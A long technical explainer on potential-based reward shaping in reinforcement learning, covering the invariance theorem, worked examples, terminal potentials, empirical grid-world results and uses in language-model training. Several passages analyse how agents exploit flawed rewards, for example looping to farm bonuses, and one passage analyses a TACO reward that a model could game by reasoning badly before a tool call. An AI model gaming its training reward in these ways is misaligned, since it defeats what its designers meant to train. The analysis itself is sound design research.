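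γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero, because γ^T shrinks to zero and Φ is bounded. The shaped return is therefore the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

This proves more than the theorem requires, because the whole ranking of policies stays the same, along with the differences in value between them. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters in practice because learners rarely find the exact optimum. Mahajan's 2025 lecture notes, *Reward Shaping*, trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975, before the method had its name.

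The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose the designer sets Φ(B) = 3 and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. In each loop, the agent then gains 3 and loses 3 one step later, when discounting reduces the loss to 2.7. Looping forever is worth 1.58 and finishing only 1.2, so the agent loops. With γ restored, looping is again worth 0 and finishing 0.9.

With discounting, an agent can collect positive shaping reward in a loop without violating the theorem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the discounted shaping reward for a loop of L steps as (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which is positive when the starting state's potential is negative. The common explanation that a loop earns nothing is therefore exact only for loops that start from a state with zero potential. If Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = −0.5, looping forever from A earns 1, but finishing now earns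 1.9, so finishing is still better by 0.9.

The theorem also gives designers a safer way to use the knowledge that a state is promising. In the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, a reward for being in a promising state made it best to stay there forever. A potential can also mark that state as promising, but the agent is rewarded only for changes in potential. Since the example is undiscounted, an agent that stays there receives Φ − Φ = 0 from the shaping and still receives the true reward of −1 at every step.

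### Why other bonuses lack the guarantee

The 1999 paper also proved a converse. If an added reward F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this result.

The idea behind the converse is that an added reward F that isn't potential-based can change which of two paths is better. Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative if its discounted total is the same along every endless path from a given state, and they prove that every conservative reward is potential-based. So if F isn't potential-based, its totals must differ between two paths from the same state. Suppose an agent can choose between those paths, and the task reward favours the one with the lower F total by less than the difference between the F totals. Adding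 F then reverses the agent's choice.

The flat bonus in the corridor does this. It adds 2.63 for looping and 0.5 for finishing, a difference of 2.13, while the task reward is only 0.9 higher for finishing. If the goal were worth 3, the task reward would be 2.7 higher for finishing, and the same bonus would do no harm. A small enough bonus would also be harmless, as it was in the six-square corridor.

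The converse therefore means that a designer who doesn't know the environment can't be sure that any other bonus is safe, though some may be harmless. It concerns only a fixed F that has to work for every task reward. Doubling the task reward is always safe, but it falls outside the converse because the added term is a copy of the task reward and so changes with the task.

The original proof of the converse allowed for any transition between states, which is why *Reward Shaping* calls the converse partial. A designer usually knows that some transitions are impossible, for example that a robot can't pass through a wall. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse generally still holds when the designer knows only which transitions are impossible. It holds as long as, whenever two different states could follow the present one, different actions could lead to them.

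Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in an endless task, an added reward does not change the optimal policy if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. Checking this requires knowing how likely each action is to lead to each state, and a designer who knows that could often compute a good policy directly.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

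In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Eric Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents. Q(s, a) stands for an agent's estimate of the return from action a in state s. After every move, the agent computes an error,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and shifts its estimate by a fraction of that error. One of Wiewiora's agents receives potential-based shaping. The other receives only the task reward, but each of its starting estimates is higher by Φ(s).

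Suppose both agents walk from A to B and then to Goal, and the shaped agent's estimates all start at zero. On the first step, the shaped agent receives 0.45 and its estimate at B is 0, so its error is 0.45. The unshaped agent receives nothing, but its starting estimate at B is 0.5, which discounts to 0.45, so its error is also 0.45. On the second step, both errors are 0.5, because the shaped agent receives 0.5 with an estimate of 0 at B, and the unshaped agent receives 1 with an estimate of 0.5.

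The general proof is by induction. If the agents have made identical changes so far, the unshaped agent's estimates are still higher by exactly Φ(s) in every state. These higher estimates add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its next error, which is the same amount that the shaped agent receives through its reward, so the error is the same for both. Because the extra Φ(s) is equal for all actions in a state, any rule that chooses by comparing the estimates for different actions, including the usual rules with some random exploration, will choose each action with the same probability for both agents.

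This makes potential-based shaping a learning bias in the strict sense. It changes which actions the agent tries early on, and the data can correct that bias. For this kind of agent, shaping follows Sutton and Barto's advice about starting values, even though it appears in the reward. The flat bonus can't be rewritten as starting values, because the agent receives it again on every step from A to B.

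Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent stores its estimates in a table should set the table's starting values instead of using shaping. A neural network has no such table, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe setting a network's starting values as challenging and sometimes undesirable, so shaping still has a practical use.

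Many current algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state, alongside the policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping leaves the critic's errors unchanged if its estimates are lower by Φ(s). This holds exactly only under certain conditions, including that the software does not rescale rewards during training. Their own setup rescales them, so the result holds only approximately there.

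### Where a run ends

The proof made the last term of the sum vanish by letting the run go on forever. Real training runs end. If a run stops after N steps in state s_N, Grześ shows, the shaped return is

original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions affect both where it ends up and how long it takes, so the middle term can change the best policy. In Grześ's example, a state with zero potential has two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent takes the second exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

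The remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The goal then has a lower potential than the square next to it, so the final step in the corridor receives a shaping reward of −0.5. This is necessary because the agent has to give back the shaping reward it collected along the way by the end of the run. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but later found that this doesn't solve the problem, because an agent whose final step starts from a state with a high potential would keep what it had collected.

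Even with a single exit, a non-zero terminal potential can make looping forever worth more than finishing. If Φ(Goal) were −2 in the corridor, finishing would be worth −0.72 and looping forever would still be worth 0. Without discounting, all terminal states may share the same non-zero potential, because the same amount is then left over in every run that ends.

The terminal rule also explains why a step penalty can be dangerous. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), so it doesn't change the optimal policy in an endless task. In a task that ends, a plain step penalty lacks the correction on the final step. For example, if a trapdoor next to A ends the run with a reward of 0 and each move carries a penalty of 2, reaching the goal is worth −2.9 and taking the trapdoor is worth −2, so the agent chooses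 the trapdoor.

When several agents learn together, the corresponding guarantee is that shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. This holds in an endless game, but shaping can change the set in a game that ends. Grześ gives the example of a two-move game with final outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10. The −10 outcome is not an equilibrium, because one of the agents can avoid it by choosing differently at the start, but giving it a large enough potential makes it one.

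Researchers disagree about what potential to use when a time limit cuts a run short. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops, as do Müller and Kudenko. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential because the agent has not reached a terminal state. This leaves an extra term in the return, which is at most about 4% of the largest potential when γ = 0.99 and the limit is 324 steps.

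The right potential at the cutoff depends on how the learner values what comes after it. If the learner assigns zero value to everything after the last step, the potential there should also be zero. If it estimates that value instead, it should keep the potential, because the estimate already includes the later shaping rewards that cancel it. A mismatch leaves an uncancelled term in the return, which could be large when runs are short.

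### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve a potential as training goes on, or learn one from data. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the optimal policy stays the same if the potential depends on time as well as on the state. The shaping reward for a move at time t becomes

γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

When the potential can change over time, the shaping rewards cancel only if the code subtracts the potential that a state had when the agent arrived, even if the designer has changed it by the time the agent leaves. Suppose Φ(B) is 0.5 each time the agent arrives at B but has dropped to 0 by the time the code calculates how much to subtract for leaving. The agent gains 0.45 on every loop and never loses it. Looping forever is then worth 2.37 and finishing is worth 1.35, so the agent does better by looping, as in the bicycle example, even though the formula looks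 potential-based.

Müller and Kudenko note that when the potential changes during learning, policy invariance still holds, but no simple change to the initial value estimates reproduces the learning process. Describing shaping as a first guess that the data correct is then less accurate, because the designer keeps revising the guess.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) also use a changing potential in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They show pairs of images from a robot task to a small model that handles both images and text. The model picks the image that looks closer to the goal, and they train a potential on its choices. They set the potential to zero at terminal states and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the shaped reward for that step is always positive.

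Their agent also learns from stored past moves. Each time the potential changes, they recompute the shaping reward for every stored move so that the agent doesn't learn from a mixture of old and new potentials. They argue that the image model's mistakes can make learning less efficient but can't make a bad policy optimal, so they can use a small, cheap model. If they used its judgements directly as the reward, every systematic mistake would become part of the goal.

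*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends time-dependent potentials to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, including the agent's history, under an added condition.

### Potentials over actions

A designer may know that an action is good without knowing how good the state it leads to is. The designer can express this with a potential that assigns a number Φ(s, a) to each action in each state. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

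With ordinary shaping, the best achievable return falls by Φ(s) for every action in the state, so the actions keep the same order. With a potential over actions, it falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions and so change their order. The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses, by taking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a) (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020).

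An agent that skips this correction can do the opposite of what the designer advised. At B in the corridor, going on to the goal is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.81. Suppose the designer recommends the goal by giving that action a potential of 0.5 and all others 0. After shaping, the values are 0.5 for the goal and 0.81 for turning back, so an agent that picks the higher value turns back. If it adds the potentials first, it compares 1 with 0.81 and goes to the goal.

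Specialists have also made mistakes with potentials over actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method for turning arbitrary advice into such potentials was claimed to guarantee policy invariance, but later work showed that the claim was wrong.

### Whether harmless shaping can be useful

Shaping that doesn't change the best policy is pointless for one kind of learner. The R-max algorithm builds a model of its environment and assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to an imaginary state of the highest possible value. Each time it learns about a new state, it works out the best policy for the whole model. Since it always follows an exactly optimal policy, shaping that preserves the optimum has no effect on its behaviour. Grześ shows that even a very informative potential has no effect on R-max if the potential is zero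 at all the unknown states.

A designer can influence R-max only through the exception for terminal states. R-max's plans stop at states that are unknown in its model, so a potential on those states changes the plans. Grześ proves that the algorithm keeps its useful optimism if those potentials are zero or higher and the true terminal states, once known, have a potential of zero. The designer then only needs to rank the unknown states by promise for the agent to explore the better ones first.

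Unlike R-max, most learners, including Q-learning agents, make many choices while their estimates are far from final, and shaping changes those choices. In the two-button task, success requires 20 correct presses in a row. If the state k is the number of correct presses so far, the best achievable return from k is γ^(19 − k). With this return as the potential Φ(k), a correct press earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns less than 0. An agent that starts with all its estimates at 0 and always takes the action with the higher estimate then makes at most one mistake at each position, so it needs no more than 20 failed attempts. The designer can set this potential without knowing which buttons are correct.

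This potential is the optimal value function, V*, which Ng, Harada and Russell recommended as a model for designers. When Φ = V*, the best achievable shaped return is zero from every state, so the agent can recognise a good action from its immediate reward. Designers seldom know V*, but they can estimate it. Klassen describes how the 1999 paper estimated it for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a grid where the agent also had to collect four flags in order, the estimate was based on the number of flags left.

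Even with a perfect potential, how well shaping works depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, and agents whose estimates all started at 1 or all at −1 still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. An agent whose estimates start too high has to try every action before it rates the good one highest, and one whose estimates start too low can settle on the first poor action it tries.

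Theoretical results differ on how much shaping can help. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons on agents that have to find a goal. The time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem if the starting values are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are high enough and the environment is deterministic. Because a potential is equivalent to a set of starting values, it could in principle make the same difference. Dai finds a much smaller effect, using a measure of how hard it is to get from one state to another. Shaping can change this measure by at most a factor of two.

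The two results are compatible because Dai's analysis concerns a learner that already explores optimistically, as R-max does, and so has less to gain from a hint about where to look. A simple learner can benefit more from a good hint, but a bad one can also harm it more. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem specifies where learning should end up but not how quickly, so a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering the agent away from the states it needs to visit.

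## What the guarantee does not cover

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn that policy faster. Shaping can greatly speed up learning or make it slower than it would be without shaping, depending largely on how closely the potential matches V*, the optimal value function. Designers rarely have an exact match, and two lines of theory show how much a rough guess can help.

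### Looking less far ahead

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) traces one explanation to Laud and DeJong. They argued in 2003 that shaping shortens the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward.

A standard learner doesn't know that it can stop looking so far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that potential-based shaping keeps the original discount factor. The learner therefore still tries to trace the effects of each action far into the future, even when the potential already sums them up. Their method changes the discount factor as well as the reward. It takes a guess h(s) at the optimal value of each state and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the agent on

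r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with discount factor λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that.

This gives up the guarantee. In the three-square corridor, where the only move from A is to B, the true values are 0.9 at A and 1 at B. Suppose the designer guesses 1.2 at A and 1 at B. At λ = 0, turning back from B earns 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and going on to the goal earns 1, so the agent turns back. At λ = 0.5, turning back is worth only about 0.95, so the agent goes on to the goal. If the designer used the same wrong guess as a potential, going to the goal would remain the best choice.

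Cheng and colleagues divide the trained policy's shortfall into regret, which comes from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving the shortened task instead of the real one. A smaller λ makes the task easier to learn but leaves more room for bias. If the guess is within ε of V* everywhere, ignoring any constant difference, the bias is at most

((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² ε

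With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 35ε. This is a worst case, but it explains why the method is meant to raise λ towards 1 as the agent gains experience.

A useful guess can come from a poor policy. In a ten-state chain where the best route runs past a penalty, the values of a random policy worked better as guesses than those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy collected less reward from the starting state, but its values followed the same trend along the chain as the true values. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the bias is smaller when the guess at each state is no higher than the most the agent could get by making one move and then receiving the guess for the next state.

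They tested the method on simulated robots with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control. In a reaching task that gave a reward of −1 per step until the arm reached its target, their method learned much faster than plain SAC. SAC did worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward. They attribute this partly to scale, because SAC is sensitive to the size of rewards and their guess for the reaching task multiplied the distance to the target by 100. The comparison also somewhat favoured their method, because they tuned SAC on the original reward and then tuned the schedule for λ, but they describe no equivalent tuning for potential-based shaping.

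On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule kept λ near 0.95 throughout, and performance fell when λ stayed above 0.98. The agent learned faster, but it trained on a shortened task the whole time, so it had no exact guarantee.

### Ruling out places to explore

An agent can also use a good guess to rule out places to look. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyse this in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* using UCBVI, an algorithm that keeps its value estimates optimistic by adding a bonus for each action. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Without outside knowledge, the algorithm may have to visit every state.

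The algorithm takes a guess Ṽ(s) at V*(s), the best achievable return from state s, and a number β ≥ 1 such that V*(s) never exceeds βṼ(s). It scales its bonuses by the guess and caps its estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Suppose the best achievable return at a junction is 0.8, and the left passage leads to a state with a guess of 0.4. With β = 1.5, the estimate for the left passage is at most 0.6, so the agent soon stops taking it and never explores the places it can reach only that way. With β = 2.5, the cap is 1, so the guess doesn't rule out the left passage.

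Their result bounds the regret, here the total return the agent loses over T runs compared with always following the best policy. In simplified form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) = O(B(Ṽ, M) log(T/δ) + Regret-UCBVI(S_remain, A, T))

M is the environment, A is the set of actions, and S_remain is the set of states that the guess can't rule out. B is the cost of ruling out the others, and it doesn't depend on T. The first term grows only logarithmically, while the second grows with √T. In the full theorem, the main term is proportional, apart from a logarithmic factor, to

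HβṼ_max √(|S_remain| |A| T)

where H is the length of a run and Ṽ_max is the largest guess. Ruling out half the states lowers this term by about 29%, and ruling out 99% lowers it by 90%. The factor βṼ_max also replaces a second factor of H in the standard bound. In a task that lasts 100 steps and pays at most 1, that replacement could matter more than the pruning.

Simulations fit this account. The guess helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor, half of which was irrelevant, but much less when it started at one end and had only one direction to explore.

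The bound doesn't measure the benefit of potential-based shaping, because Gupta and colleagues never add a difference of potentials to the reward. Their method also depends more on the guess Ṽ than potential-based shaping does. If βṼ(s) is below the true value on the best route, the cap can keep the agent from finding that route. They suggest choosing β during training by comparing the returns from different settings.

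### Matching the potential to the learner

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's starting estimates don't suit it, as the 25-by-25 grid showed. Müller and Kudenko derive a correction. When a Q-learning agent tries an action for the first time, its estimate for that action rises only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting estimate for every action. The shaped reward should therefore be above this threshold for moves that make progress and below it for other moves.

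Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to every reward except the last one in a run. The right shift is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. Suppose γ is 0.95, all estimates start at 0, and each step costs 1. A potential between 0 and 1 can add at most 0.95 to a step, so every move looks bad at first. A shift of b = 1 cancels the step cost and leaves only the potential's own signal.

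This shift also lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so the agent receives about 20 extra reward on the last step, wherever the run ends. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, this made training unreliable. Some agents found the goal very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where the time limit had once stopped them, because they had received the extra reward there too.

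The shift mattered for neural networks too. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, only shifts of 0 and 1 gave reliable solutions, and 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, where each step of balancing a pole gives a reward of 1, agents did well with shifts of 0 or less and failed almost completely with positive ones.

The effect of a shift is easier to see if the shaping reward is split in two:

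γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket measures progress, and the agent receives the remaining term on every step whether or not it makes progress. If potentials are positive, this term is a small penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 0.5, a move that raises the potential by less than about 0.005 earns a negative shaping reward. If potentials are negative, the agent receives a small positive reward even for standing still.

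### A test in two grid worlds

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much these details matter by training 160 agents with PPO, ten for each combination of reward, task and view. They registered their designs in advance but chose the last ten runs after seeing earlier results.

Both tasks take place on a 9-by-9 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening lies between them. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the run with no reward. The map changes every run, and a run stops after 324 steps. The agent gets a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for a faster route. It has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around itself.

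One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both started at −1 and rose to 0 at the goal. In the table, success is the area under the learning curve, roughly the average success rate over all of training. Early deaths are the share of runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Measure, task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
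|---|---|---|---|
| Success, LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Success, LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Success, SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Success, SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Early deaths, LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.225 | 0.533 | 0.289 |
| Early deaths, LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.187 | 0.582 | 0.430 |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised success by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one. The first result is borderline (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the second is clearer (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on LavaCrossing, and it made learning significantly worse on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view.

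The reason seems to be exploration. Unshaped agents soon learned to avoid lava, and most of their later failures were runs that timed out before they had found the opening. Shortest-path distance guides agents through the opening, while straight-line distance often guides them toward the barrier. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a drone study by Zhang and colleagues that found a similar pattern. At the highest speed, drones succeeded 0% of the time with straight-line distance and 43.75% with shortest-path distance, though that reward wasn't exactly potential-based. A shortest-path potential also requires a map. The program that computed the reward had the full map, so the agents learned from information they couldn't see. The experiment doesn't separate the value of that information from the value of shaping.

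A third reward gave the agent a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but no penalty for increasing it. All 20 agents trained with it failed completely. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 per round trip. Repeated forever with γ = 0.99, this gives a discounted return of about 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The straight-line potential used the same distances, so the failure came from the form of the bonus.

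The extra deaths come from the rule that terminal states must have zero potential. Lava is a terminal state, so an agent that steps into it moves from a negative potential to 0 and immediately receives the difference as shaping reward. With the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway along the route gives about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole run, dying and reaching the goal give the same total discounted shaping reward, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent with poor estimates can still be drawn to the larger immediate reward. The death rates were an exploratory result, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar had derived this effect from the formula.

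Another experiment lowered the potential of the squares beside lava to keep agents away from it. Success didn't change, and the early death rate was 0.563. The terminal rule helps explain why. The lower potential discourages an agent from entering a square beside the lava, but once the agent is there, stepping into the lava earns it even more reward.

One failure is still unexplained. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential went round in loops and never learned, although every unshaped agent did. The per-step term was an obvious possible cause. Because the potential was negative, this term gave the agents a little reward on every step, and in the failed runs timing out earned more undiscounted reward (2.51–2.77) than reaching the goal (2.11–2.14).

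Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of the ten new agents still never learned, and loops were about as common as before, so the per-step term can't be the whole explanation. They suggest, but did not test, two other explanations: an agent with a small view may struggle to estimate values that now depend on its position on the whole map, or the software's rescaling of rewards may be responsible. They also found no clear evidence that the size of the view changed the benefit of shaping.

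Although these are two small tasks with one set of PPO settings, they show that two potentials with the same guarantee can produce very different agents after three million steps.

### Potentials from pretrained models

Few designers have a map from which to compute shortest paths, so some researchers now get potentials from models trained on text and images. The two small models that Müller and Kudenko used in 2026 were often inaccurate. Each was asked to pick which of two images was closer to the goal. One model did this for four simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, and the other for three simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave. When they chose one, they were right between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. On all four robot-arm tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the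 time, whichever order the images were in.

Agents still learned faster with the models' judgements than with the sparse reward on five tasks, and slightly faster on the two robot-arm tasks where the judgements were no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly to the reward instead of using it as a potential, the score interfered with learning on three of the five tasks.

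It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the models' answers being correct. In a separate test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate. Learning improved once at least 60% of the answers were right. But even agents trained on answers that were all wrong eventually did better than agents with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping signal may have made exploration more efficient.

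Their guarantee is also less certain because the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma lists their claim of policy invariance as unverified. If the program recomputes both terms of every stored move with the current potential, each version of the potential gives a valid case of fixed shaping, but the agent learns from a series of differently shaped tasks, which the theorem for changing potentials doesn't by itself cover.

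Language models are better at judging progress in text. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven pretrained models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments. On average, the models identified the more advanced of two partly finished attempts 92.5% of the time. They were less accurate at placing a single attempt on a list of milestones, averaging 74.7%. Each milestone has a number from 0 (no progress) to 1 (completion), which serves as the potential. The milestones come from the task description and one successful expert attempt.

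### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Exact shaping has no effect in the simplest version of GRPO, which gives each answer one total score. This is true even of a potential that measures progress, which seems ideal for training a language model because the model otherwise often gets one score at the end of a long task. If there is no discounting and the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards in every answer add up to minus the potential of the prompt. All answers to the same prompt share that number, so subtracting the group average removes it.

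Shaping can affect the updates if the algorithm scores each step separately, by the reward from that step onward. Exact shaping then subtracts the current state's potential from the score. This can make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction, because the potential is the same whichever action the model takes next. To reward early progress for its own sake, a designer has to depart from exact shaping.

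Zhao and colleagues do so openly. They add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step but discount the resulting rewards by a smaller factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Because the two discount factors differ, the potentials along the way don't cancel. Suppose γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. A run that reaches the halfway milestone on its first step and then stalls scores 0.5. A run that makes no progress for three steps and then completes the task scores 0.25, even though it receives both the task reward and the full rise in potential. With ρ = 1, the scores would be 0.5 and 2.

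The paper states that the result isn't the classical policy-invariant form. A second departure from that form is that the potential at completion is 1 instead of 0, so even at ρ = 1, an unfinished run keeps credit for the milestones it has reached.

The method beat GRPO with only a final reward in all six combinations of model and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points averaged over three runs. The largest gain was on ScienceWorld, where success rose from 66.4% to 74.7%. The method also scores steps separately and uses an expert attempt for each task, so the gains support the method as a whole but don't show how much the potential contributed.

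Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, apply a similar idea to a model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image. They make the model answer once before it uses the tool and again afterwards. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, and the value of the tool call is the change in score between the two answers. They cite earlier work on turn-by-turn potentials as their "soundness anchor". The change in score resembles a change in potential, where the potential is the score of the answer the model would give at that moment.

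That potential is a problem because it depends on the model being trained. Feng and colleagues argue that the model gains nothing by writing its answer early, because this raises both scores equally. Their argument doesn't rule out a gain from reasoning badly before the tool call and correcting the mistake afterwards. A model that does this earns a difference of 2, while a model that was right all along earns 0. The sum here starts after the model has done some reasoning, whereas in exact shaping it would start from the prompt, which the model can't change.

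Normalisation changes the signal further. Suppose one tool call in a group of eight turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the other seven change nothing. The difference is 2 for the first call and 0 for the rest. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, these become about 2.6 and −0.4, so calls that changed nothing are now penalised. Feng and colleagues also switch this signal off when a tool call makes the answer worse, and penalise the call through the final answer instead. Gains and losses therefore no longer cancel as they would in exact shaping.

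The model averaged 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar system. The systems differed in training, so the gap is only indirect evidence that the reward helped.

Bahrpeyma explains that if a potential depends on the learner's own parameters, the proof can apply only to an enlarged problem whose state includes those parameters. This doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task stays the same. An inaccurate potential is a smaller problem, because the theorem allows any fixed potential, however wrong. But if a program estimates a state's value afresh each time it needs it, the amounts added and subtracted for that state may not cancel.

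Many language models learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem assumes the task reward is already known and correct, whereas a reward model only estimates what people want. Exact shaping would preserve the best policy for that estimate, even if the policy is best only because the estimate is wrong.

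## Guidance that acts on behaviour instead of reward

A designer can also leave the task reward alone and guide the agent's behaviour directly. This guidance takes four main forms:

- A change to the choice of action. The designer can make advised actions look better at the moment of choice, let an adviser take over some of the time, or forbid certain actions altogether (masking).
- A change to the starting point. The agent begins with estimates or a policy that already favour some actions. For simple learners, a potential does the same job.
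- Extra data. The agent learns from attempts recorded by a person or another program.
- A penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one the agent had before training. Designers write this penalty as part of the reward, so it sits on the boundary between guidance and added reward.

The three-square corridor shows the benefit of keeping advice out of the reward. At B, going on to the goal is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.81. Suppose a trainer wrongly approves of turning back, and the designer encodes that approval as 0.5. One Q-learning agent adds 0.5 to its estimate for turning back whenever it chooses an action, but learns only from the task reward. A second agent receives the 0.5 as reward each time it turns back. Once their estimates have settled, both agents turn back. The first does so because 0.81 plus 0.5 is 1.31, which is more than 1. The second does so because,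 with the added reward, looping forever is worth 2.63.

The designer then notices the mistake and withdraws the advice. The first agent goes to the goal the next time it is at B, because its own estimates were always right. The second still values turning back at 2.63 and needs five more trips round the loop to unlearn this, even if it replaces its old estimate completely at every step.

If a designer uses a mask to forbid an action that the best policy needs, the agent never gathers data about that action, so further training can't correct the mistake. Masks are therefore safest for actions that are impossible or certain to be useless, such as illegal moves in a board game.

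### Eight ways to use a trainer's approval

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared many of these options directly. Knox and Stone started from TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the person's feedback for each action in each state. An agent can act on Ĥ alone by always picking the action with the highest predicted feedback. Such agents had learned quickly in earlier tests, but agents that learned from the task reward often overtook them later, so Knox and Stone wanted to combine the fast early learning with the better later performance.

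They tested the methods on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, using a SARSA(λ) learner. Like Q-learning, SARSA(λ) estimates the value of each action, but it bases its estimates on the actions it takes. They used two feedback models from a group of 19 trainers, one typical and one the best of the group. They ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run. The table compares each method's total reward over the 500 episodes with that of the learner without feedback.

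| Use of the feedback model | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Add it to the reward, with a fading weight | Higher |
| Give it to the agent as an extra input | Lower |
| Train the starting estimates to match it | No consistent gain |
| Add it to the estimates permanently, for both choosing and learning | Higher |
| Offer "do what the model recommends" as an extra action | Lower with the typical trainer, higher with the best |
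| Add it to the estimates only when choosing, with a fading weight (action biasing) | Highest |
| Let it choose the action, with a fading probability (control sharing) | Second highest |
| Turn it into a potential | Little change |

The fading weights shrank by 2% after each episode, so they halved about every 34 episodes.

Action biasing beat adding the feedback to the reward, but the fading bonus also beat the learner without feedback. The results in the table come from agents whose estimates started low, at about −120. When the estimates started at 0, only the fading bonus consistently improved final performance.

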